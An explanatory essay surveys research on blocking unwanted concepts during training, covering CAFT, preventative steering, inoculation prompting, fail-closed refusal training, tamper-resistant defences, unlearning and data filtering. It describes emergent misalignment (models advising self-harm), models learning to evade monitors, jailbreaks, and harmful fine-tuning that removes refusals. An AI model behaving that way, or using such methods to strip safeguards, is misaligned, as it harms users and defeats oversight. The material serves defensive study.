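A developer who edits a finished model cannot control how later training affects the edit. Blocking a concept during fine-tuning keeps the intervention in place at every step while the weights adapt. But if the concept helps the model fit the training data, the model may learn to represent it in another way that isn't blocked.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

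Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called a general form of this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring option, and its designers add a penalty to rule that option out. The system may then pick the most similar option that escapes the penalty. In his example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it plans to give them cocaine, and when they penalise every known drug, it starts to research a new one.

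The argument assumes that the system searches for high-scoring options, that nobody can list all the options similar to a bad one, and that the designers can't say exactly what they object to. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square has the same effect.

The argument applies to training even if no sensible developer would build an AI that maximises a stated goal minus a list of penalties. Although the network plans nothing, gradient descent searches billions of weights for a lower loss, and a developer who blocks a concept has only an estimate of how the network represents it. But the argument holds only if the acceptable options score worse than the neighbours of the bad one. If an acceptable option scores just as well, moving back towards the blocked one does not lower the loss.

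### Data that require a concept and data that only permit it

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes a case where no acceptable option exists. A model trained on arithmetic solutions written in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. A developer who wants only the arithmetic might find a direction $r$ for pirate speech and subtract the part of each gradient $g$ along it, leaving $g - (r \cdot g)\,r$. According to Goodfire, this eventually fails if the data require the concept, because the model learns a new way to express it.

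The essay gives no measurements for this example, but the reasoning is sound. All the training answers are in pirate slang, so a model that writes plain English has a higher loss until it starts writing like a pirate.

Other researchers at the company calculated how quickly a blocked concept returns in a small linear network. The input in Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, has wanted features $x_c$ and an unwanted feature $x_u$. An encoder computes $z = Wx$, a fixed projection $P$ removes the directions that carried $x_u$ when the block began, and the output is $\hat y = w^\top P z$. If $\delta$ is the error on an example and $W_u$ is the column of $W$ that reads the unwanted feature, gradient descent changes that column by

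$$\dot W_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}(\delta\, x_u),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The old encoding receives no gradient and stays frozen. A new one starts to grow at once along $Pw$, the direction that the output already uses to read the wanted features. Its speed depends on how strongly the remaining error correlates with the unwanted feature.

Suppose the correct output is $x_c + x_u$, where the two features are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. If $x_u$ is blocked, the model can output only $x_c$. The error is then $-x_u$, and its correlation with $x_u$ is −1, so training rebuilds the concept.

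Now suppose the right output is $x_c$, and the two features are equal in every training example. A model that relies only on $x_c$ makes no error, so the blocked feature does not return. But if the model relied on each feature for half of its output before the block, the block leaves an error of $-x_c/2$, which correlates equally with both features. If $w$ stays fixed, the two encodings grow at the same rate until the model relies on the wanted feature for three quarters of its output and on the unwanted one for a quarter. An equally good alternative therefore removes the pressure to relearn the blocked feature only once the model has learned that alternative.

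### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues developed Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) in 2025 for cases where a model could learn to use an unwanted concept from its training data but doesn't need it to fit the data. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as advising users to hurt themselves. A developer who notices this can add examples of good answers to the training data. CAFT is meant for problems the developer can't see in the model's behaviour, so it uses no examples of bad answers.

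The developer first collects activations on the training data, or on a fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary chat prompts, and breaks them into directions. One way is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which fine-tuning changed the activations most. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, usually called features, often have a recognisable meaning.

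A person then reads the texts that activate each direction and marks the ones that represent an unwanted concept. In the insecure-code experiment, some directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the original model while replacing each activation vector $h$ with

$$h - QQ^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the marked directions. After training, the model runs without this projection.

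Since a weight's gradient is an error multiplied by an input, the projection blocks learning in two ways. Weights that read from the residual stream receive no input along the marked directions, and weights that write to it receive no error along them. CAFT still lets every weight change, unlike gradient masking, which limits which weights particular data can update.

CAFT reduced misalignment 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model when it used directions from principal component analysis. Both models could still write insecure code. To check whether CAFT just made the models learn less, Casademunt and colleagues also trained models on fewer code examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models at the same rate of insecure code. Directions people chose by meaning also worked better than random directions or the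 largest ones.

Two multiple-choice tasks tested the case of equally good solutions more directly. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in the training data also always matched a gender stereotype about a profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions, on topics such as sport and grammar, and the model was supposed to learn to ignore one of them. In both tasks, the intended and unintended rules gave the same answer in every training example.

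Casademunt and colleagues then tested the models on examples where the two rules disagreed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models usually followed the unintended rule, and their accuracy was close to 0% in some cases. CAFT raised accuracy to nearly 100% in some of these cases, and it worked better here with sparse autoencoders than with principal component analysis. CAFT failed when one question was about subject–verb agreement and the other about pronouns, because the researchers struggled to find separate directions for such similar topics.

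Both rules predicted every training answer, so the loss could not have favoured either one. Ordinary training presumably produced the unintended rule because the model could learn it faster. CAFT removed that advantage, and once the model had learned the intended rule, there was no remaining error to push it towards the unintended one.

### Leaks in the blocked subspace

Casademunt and colleagues warn that the blocked subspace may be "leaky", letting the model learn the concept through other directions. The model might also learn a different unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to block.

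Fel and colleagues measured such a leak in DINOv2, an image model that they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. All 2,066 training pictures showed either landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. At layer 9, they applied LEACE, an erasure method that makes the average activations the same for both backgrounds. A new linear probe then scored only 0.59 at detecting the background, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes could detect the background again.

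The average activations no longer differed between land and water backgrounds, but the way activations varied together still did. For example, two activations might have the same sign on land and opposite signs on water. Each could average zero on both backgrounds, but the sign of their product would still identify the background.

The concept can also move to a new direction. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised the classifier for relying on the background. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the network began representing the background along a different one. When they re-estimated the direction every 50 training steps, the penalty tracked these changes, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%. Accuracy with ordinary training was 51.6%.

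Longer training can expose a leak that a short run misses. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that cause emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model behave better when reversed. They selected 20 such features at layer 20 and fine-tuned the model with an added penalty. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

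$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k \max\!\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation in the model in training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activation in the original. Features that fall with misalignment get the opposite penalty.

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A milder penalty, applied in six subject areas, cut misalignment by 93% on average and raised incoherence by only 2.7 percentage points.

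All of those runs made a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, reaching about 32% in one model after two passes. The blocked features remained suppressed throughout, so they did not cause the return. Freezing every layer after layer 20 did not prevent it. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 activations for each generated token with those of the original model, misalignment fell to zero.

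The misalignment must therefore have passed through layer 20 in a form the penalty did not cover. A new search at that layer found 20 more features with about 60% of the original set's effect on behaviour, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy in a real network. A generally malicious model may predict bad financial advice slightly better than one that is bad only at finance. If so, part of the training error would still have pushed the model towards general malice. Training against a monitor can likewise teach a model to evade the monitor while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

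### Preventative steering

Another approach is to supply the unwanted trait from outside during training, so that the weights don't need to learn it. Preventative steering does this with a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations for a character trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can extract the vector from a description of the trait. The vector $v$ is the model's average activation on responses that show the trait minus its average on responses that suppress it. Preventative steering adds $v$ during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards, whereas a developer suppressing the trait in a finished model would subtract a multiple of $v$ on every run.

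Suppose the training text shows the trait so strongly that the best fit requires a shift of 3 along $v$. If steering supplies $a$ and the weights supply $s$, the loss is $\tfrac12(3 - a - s)^2$, and gradient descent changes $s$ in proportion to $3 - a - s$. Without steering, $s$ rises from 0 to 3. With $a = 3$, $s$ stays at 0, so once steering is removed, the model shows no more of the trait than it did before training. With $a = 5$, $s$ falls to −2, so the model then shows less of the trait than it did before training.

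Cancelling the gradient for $s$ leaves the error in place. The model still needs a shift of 3, and any other weight that can produce it is still trained on that error. Projecting out a gradient therefore blocks only one way of producing the shift, whereas preventative steering removes the error signal.

CAFT may sometimes work by steering too. If a model's activations are normally at −2 along the direction for a trait, setting them to zero adds 2, which pushes the model towards the trait during training. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by separating CAFT's effects on activations and gradients. Changing only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT in one of their two models but did nothing in the other, where blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. Blocking the gradients can therefore be enough when the data also allow a harmless solution, as they did here.

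Preventative steering interferes less with what the model is supposed to learn than steering a finished model does. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning new facts can also make a model more likely to hallucinate, that is, to state things it doesn't know. The table shows the model's accuracy on the new facts, with each steering strength chosen to bring hallucination back to its original level.

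| Condition | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering the finished model | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering while training on harmless medical data. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, as expected from the example with $a = 5$.

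Suppression was much weaker when the training data was designed to show the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on such data, which raised trait scores to 89–100%. At the strongest steering setting, hallucination scores were still 70–95% and sycophancy scores 28–76%. They steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all layers, which may explain part of the difference.

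The steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Attack success on HarmBench, a set of such requests, fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B when the steering targeted hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage. Steering against sycophancy raised attack success in Llama 3.1 8B from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed both changes. Each result comes from a single run.

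A prompt, rather than a vector, can supply the trait during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and removed it after training. This almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three datasets. But the model may learn to show the trait only when a prompt resembles the instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues found that related prompts could bring the trait back, even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant".

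Riché and colleagues therefore supplied the trait through a small set of added weights, which they trained on the trait alone and then froze. They attached these weights while the model learned its real task and discarded them afterward. In the basic version, they found no new prompts of this kind that revived the trait. Random frozen weights of the same size did not suppress the trait, which supports the idea that training has less to learn when something else already supplies it.

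They also compared several methods in nine experiments, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. On average, the added weights gave the best trade-offs, followed by preventative steering and inoculation prompting, then CAFT. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how large these differences are.

### Rerouting as a safeguard

The tendency to find another route can also be useful when developers want to keep the blocked behaviour. Refusal of harmful requests often depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream, and removing that direction makes many models comply. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) call such models "fail-open" because one failure turns off the protection. They found that six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) all reduced activity along this direction.

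Their method removes the direction during training and requires the model to refuse anyway. At each iteration, an optimiser searches for a direction that causes refusals when added to harmless prompts and prevents them when removed from harmful ones. If $Q_k$ is a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $k$ directions found so far, the training procedure replaces every activation on harmful prompts with

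$$\text{MFA}_k(h) = h - Q_kQ_k^\top h,$$

at all layers and tokens. The model then trains on refusals to 5,000 harmful prompts with this block in place. On 4,700 harmless prompts, it trains without the block to stay close to the original model's answers. The next iteration looks for the direction that refusal now depends on and blocks that one as well. Coalson and Hong ran ten iterations.

CAFT and this method use the same kind of projection, but in CAFT the model can fit the training data without the blocked concept. In this method, every harmful prompt is paired with a refusal, so the loss stays high until the model learns another way to refuse. Goodfire's example was similar, since the model could fit the data only by producing pirate speech.

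Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Three of the attacks optimised their prompts against the defended models, which makes the result more convincing. The best competing defence reached 2.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. However, its models answered only 77.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 88.5% for the new method. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and Llama 2 answered only 46% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, down from 72%.

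To check whether the new routes were independent, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 model. Attack success rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with only the newest direction blocked at each iteration, removing all ten raised attack success to 97%, because the model had been able to keep depending on the earlier directions.

However, only the first five of the ten directions the model learned were clearly active on harmful prompts, and the other five were almost inactive. Jailbreaks weakened the first five by 10% to 58%, in patterns that differed between attacks. Coalson and Hong suggest that later iterations produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for single directions cannot find, much as the bird classifier kept the background in a form that linear probes missed. These extra routes protect against prompts that suppress some of them, but fine-tuning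 on answers that comply with harmful requests would create an error signal against all of them at once.

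## Making a finished model resist retraining

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot control what others train it on, but they can change the weights before release so that later training restores an unwanted capability slowly or ruins the model in the process. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) classifies fifteen such defences, twelve of them published since 2025.

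An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can target either property. Twelve of the fifteen defences try to stop the model from learning to comply with harmful requests by weakening the effect of the attacker's error signal, a strategy that Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. The other three use self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but makes it damage the model's general ability.

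### Four training objectives

All fifteen defences build on an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$. The term $\mathcal{L}_s$ is high when the model fails to refuse harmful requests, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is high when it does badly on ordinary tasks. The attacker wants to lower the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$, which is high when the model assigns low probability to compliant answers to harmful requests.

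One group of defences tries to put the model in a stable basin, a region of weights where it stays aligned if something shifts it slightly:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta).$$

Training searches for the most damaging shift $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta$ and lowers the loss with that shift applied. The defence Vaccine, for example, shifts the activations at every layer, because harmful fine-tuning makes them drift. The objective doesn't cover shifts outside $\Delta$.

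Another approach removes information that harmful training could use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \beta \mathcal{L}_h + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\mathcal{D}_h),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_h$ is a set of harmful requests and answers. In RepNoise, $R_{\text{purge}}$ measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it makes them more like noise and gives the attacker's gradient less to work with.

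A developer can also simulate the attack on a copy of the model and penalise the outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h).$$

Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalises the resulting drop in loss on harmful data. CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but it trains the model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token after that step, so harmful retraining can destroy the model's general abilities.

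The last objective, a coupling trap, adds a term that links harmful progress to general damage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\mathcal{D}_h, \mathcal{D}_c),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ contains ordinary tasks. If $g_h$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the harmful and capability losses, a small harmful step changes the capability loss by about $-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_c$. SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions, so this change is positive. If both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the capability loss by 0.05. But the gradients change as the weights move, and after release nothing keeps them opposed.

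The categories overlap. KT-IPA combines information removal with simulated attacks. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under stable basins in their table but under simulated attacks in their text.

### Longer simulated attacks

Simulating an attack takes training time, so most defences simulate only a short one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which makes longer simulations practical by reusing their results. PATCHER runs a simulated attack on a copy of the model, records the total change in the weights, and then trains the model to keep refusing when that change is added to its current weights. It reuses each recorded change for up to 1,000 training steps.

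The test attack on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ran for more than six times as many steps as the simulated one. Afterwards, 18% of harmful requests from the AdvBench collection succeeded, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. Protection can therefore last longer than the simulated attack, but it depended heavily on the attack data. When the attack used harmful answers from a less familiar source, the success rates were 71% and 76% respectively. Larger attack datasets also weakened the defence. Lengthening the simulation helped up to about 300 steps and made less difference after that.

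TAR, an earlier defence based on simulated attacks, ended at 91% in the first comparison, worse than ordinary safety training. Such results are hard to compare across papers because they use different attacks, metrics and assumptions about the attacker. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that tests 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, describes a reproducibility crisis in the field.

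### How flatness slows relearning

Sharpness-aware unlearning applies the stable-basin idea to forgotten knowledge. Fan and colleagues take the usual unlearning objective and add an adversary that can move the weights a short distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, so the inner maximum finds the nearby weights at which most of the knowledge returns. For small $\rho$, the worst shift points along the gradient of $\ell_f$, which gives

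$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

Training makes the model forget while keeping the slope of the forget loss small. The technique comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method developed to help networks generalise.

A small slope slows relearning because a step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss by about $\eta\|g\|^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step lowers the loss by about 0.4 when the slope is 2 but by only 0.004 when the slope is 0.2, so making the slope ten times smaller makes the step a hundred times less effective.

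Fan and colleagues tested SAM and four other smoothing techniques with NPO on Zephyr-7B. Random smoothing averages the forget loss over random shifts, and weight averaging combines weights from several points in training. Of the other two, one penalises the slope of the loss and the other penalises how quickly that slope changes. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU and on the WMDP biology questions.

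| Method | MMLU | Biology before relearning | After 20 samples | After 60 samples | After three passes over 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with slope penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

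SAM gave the best protection in every test, but retraining on 60 samples still restored most of the lost accuracy. On MMLU, all six versions scored far below the original model's roughly 59%, so the unlearning itself did considerable damage.

The hundredfold slowdown in the example assumes plain gradient descent. Fine-tuning usually relies on AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Unlearning* that, in the simplest case, every weight then moves by the same amount regardless of its slope. Progress per step is proportional to the slope instead of its square, so a surface ten times flatter slows the first step only tenfold.

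A flatter surface may also let the attacker take larger steps, because gradient descent becomes unstable when its steps are too large for the curvature. Rosati and colleagues therefore expect simple flattening to offer little resistance. They tested Llama 3.1 8B at five learning rates. At the four higher rates, the model took 43 to 73 steps to pass 60% on the biology questions after unlearning with NPO and SAM, and 40 to 66 steps after NPO alone. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs. At the lowest rate, neither model reached 60% within 510 steps, and accuracy reached 46% with SAM and 51% with NPO alone.

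*SAUL* (2026) adds a second kind of flatness, which keeps performance on retained material stable when the weights change slightly. According to the paper, robustness to such changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, does the opposite of flattening. It raises the curvature so much that ordinary training steps wreck the model, but it leaves the model's answers almost unchanged. At sufficient strength, it stopped the biology knowledge from returning at every learning rate they tried. However, they prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore normal training speed using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model.

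### Changing the unlearning loss or the update

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger resistance with a method called JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions on the forget set and to match the original model's probabilities on the retain set. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

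Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which has no upper bound. If the model gives the target token a probability $q$, the total sizes of the two gradients on the logits are

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{Jensen–Shannon: } q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

At $q = 0.01$, these are 1.98 and 0.046. The KL loss has its largest gradient at the start, when the model still matches the original and the retain loss has zero gradient. JensUn's gradient starts small, which gives the retain loss time to limit the damage.

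Singh and colleagues trained a Llama model with three billion parameters to unlearn 100 facts about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every rephrasing of the question. Accuracy on these facts fell from 76% to 0%, while accuracy on related events fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. The next table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts after a longer unlearning run of 400 steps and again after further training. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

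| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The longer run was necessary. After 200 steps of JensUn, training on the retain set brought accuracy back to 23%.

In a harder test, Singh and colleagues trained the JensUn model on the forgotten answers about two events and asked about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The model did not recover most of the knowledge, but the events have little in common, so training on facts about one may be a poor way to revive facts about another. When they trained on half of the 20 questions about Salem, the model correctly answered only 1 of the other 10. This is a closer test of recovery, but ten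 questions are too few to rule out a true recovery rate of 30%.

The gradient calculation helps explain why JensUn preserves other abilities, but it explains less well why the forgetting lasts. If models relearn easily when their weights stay close to the originals, a gentle method should be easier to reverse. The forgetting may last partly because JensUn does little damage to retained knowledge, so harmless data produce little error to correct. Singh and colleagues also unlearned five phrasings of each question, which may have kept the model from just suppressing one form of answer. No experiment separated these effects.

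Choi and colleagues keep existing losses but change how the optimiser updates the weights. They decompose the gradient of each weight matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ lists the gradient's strengths along separate directions, and update the matrix by $-\eta\,UV^\top$. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the matrix a hundred times as far along the first, whereas this spectral update moves it equally far along both. They approximate the update because computing it exactly would take too much compute.

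Choi and colleagues made models forget 10% of TOFU, then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten material. For each of the three losses, less of that material could be extracted from the retrained spectral version than from the retrained AdamW version. With NPO, the spectral version stayed close to a model that had never learned the material. They suggest that the spectral update moves the model's representations further from the originals, so that undoing it takes more training. Equal-sized updates might also erase weak traces that ordinary unlearning leaves, but the experiment did not test this. The result may not hold for knowledge from pretraining, and they did not report a relearning test on hazardous knowledge.

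A model that scores low after unlearning may also keep most of its ability to learn. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a model that had never seen certain TOFU authors, trained it to suppress answers about them, and then trained it on other facts about the same authors. This later training raised extraction strength from 0.112 to 0.326 when the suppression used NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 when it used RMU. Their own method finds the neurons that change most when a copy of the model learns forbidden material, then lowers those neurons' inputs until their activation functions are almost flat, so that little error passes through them during later training. It resisted new learning better than the unlearning methods they compared it with. But when they blocked learning through the 10% of channels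 that seemed most important, the gain fell by only 24%, so the rest of the network could still do most of the learning.

### Six defences under continued training

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences hold when an attacker keeps training the model. They applied six of the fifteen defences to Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr models with seven or eight billion parameters. The six were Vaccine, VAA and sharpness-aware unlearning (stable basins), Booster and CTRAP (simulated attacks), and SDD (a coupling trap). They trained each defended model on harmful answers for three epochs at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. An automated judge scored the models' answers to new harmful requests from 0 to 1, and four multiple-choice tests measured capability.

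In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). Most defended models started near zero, so comparing them with undefended models is more informative than the increase alone. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same part of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences provided little delay.

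Some attacks reduced the model's general ability, by very different amounts. Vaccine on Llama 2 failed outright at the highest learning rate, where harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse, but on Zephyr capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness reached 0.521. VAA on Qwen3 disrupted the attack much more. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, and capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about chance on four-choice questions.

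VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception, since harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence had reduced capability to 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so a developer using it would have had to release a much weaker model.

Each result comes from a single run. The attack repeated the same 9,000 examples, so the experiment measures the effect of longer training, not of more varied data. The experiment tested no defence based on removing information. Zloczower and colleagues also adapted sharpness-aware unlearning, which was developed for hazardous knowledge, to refusals, so its failure is only indirect evidence about how well it would stop a model from relearning biology it had unlearned.

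### A fixed defence and a budget chosen later

The developer has to finish the defence before release, but the attacker sees the weights and then decides how long to train. A defence that holds for $N$ steps will fail against an attacker who can train for longer, and the developer can no longer respond. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier research on attacks against machine learning that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. By that standard, TAR offers little protection for the biology questions. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, it kept accuracy below 60% for 66 to 126 steps, at learning rates where the untreated model reached 60% in 10 to 30.

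The argument shows that an attacker can exceed any finite $N$, but not that $N$ must be small. If restoring a capability took as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it, the attacker would gain nothing from whatever remained in the weights. The argument doesn't apply to a defence that keeps the model ruined however long the attacker trains, although none of the six did this reliably.

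Delay is more useful when someone other than the attacker controls the training. A company that sells fine-tuning can limit the number of steps, test the model during the run and withhold the result. A customer with harmless data also has no reason to continue once the model has learned the intended task, so a moderate delay may be enough to preserve the model's refusals. Rosati and colleagues call preventing such accidental damage a safety problem and defending against a motivated attacker a security problem. When attackers can download the weights, delay only makes retraining more work, and one attacker can do that work and share the retrained model with everyone else.

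## Keeping a capability out of the weights

A defence added to a finished model leaves many of the mechanisms behind a capability in place, and later training can reconnect them. Developers can avoid this by producing weights that never contained those mechanisms, either by controlling what the model learns during pretraining or by training fresh weights to copy the model's wanted behaviour. An attacker can still teach such a model the missing subject, so these methods are best judged by comparing the training this takes with the training needed to restore a suppressed capability.

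### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter to keep hazardous biology out of the training data. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a text search kept every pretraining document with fewer than two of those terms. About 92% of the documents therefore skipped the second stage, in which a small classifier selected documents to remove. The classifier used about 0.8% as much computation as training the model.

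O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document the search flagged, or 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. They used some of the remaining documents twice when training the filtered models, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. They saw no loss in performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

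Multiple-choice scores can overstate a filtered model's knowledge. On the WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer gives an accuracy of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Clues such as answer length may explain why one of these models started with a much higher score than the unlearned model in Rosati and colleagues' comparison.

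The main attack fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model's activations on harmful text to be perpendicular to the original ones. Circuit Breaking had left the capability in the weights, so training on harmless data could restore it.

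O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents containing false biology to the training data, expecting false knowledge to be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because text that merely sounded like biology helped them exploit clues in the questions. Filtered models can also still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

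Ten thousand steps is a large budget by the standard of earlier defences, but it costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

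### Filtering individual tokens

A harmless document can contain a few sentences on a forbidden subject, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2 learned basic French from the little French quoted in some of its English training documents. A document filter must either keep these fragments or delete the whole document.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A travel article with one sentence on how to treat malaria would lose that sentence and keep the rest. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They used sparse-autoencoder features to mark medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on that sample to label the training data.

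Loss masking, the milder variant, keeps medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal, the stricter variant, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model can't use it as context.

They measured the effect by asking how much compute an ordinary model needs to become equally good at predicting medical text. If the filtered model used compute $C$ and an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss with compute $C_{\text{match}}$, the slowdown is

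$$\frac{C}{C_{\text{match}}}.$$

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse on biology.

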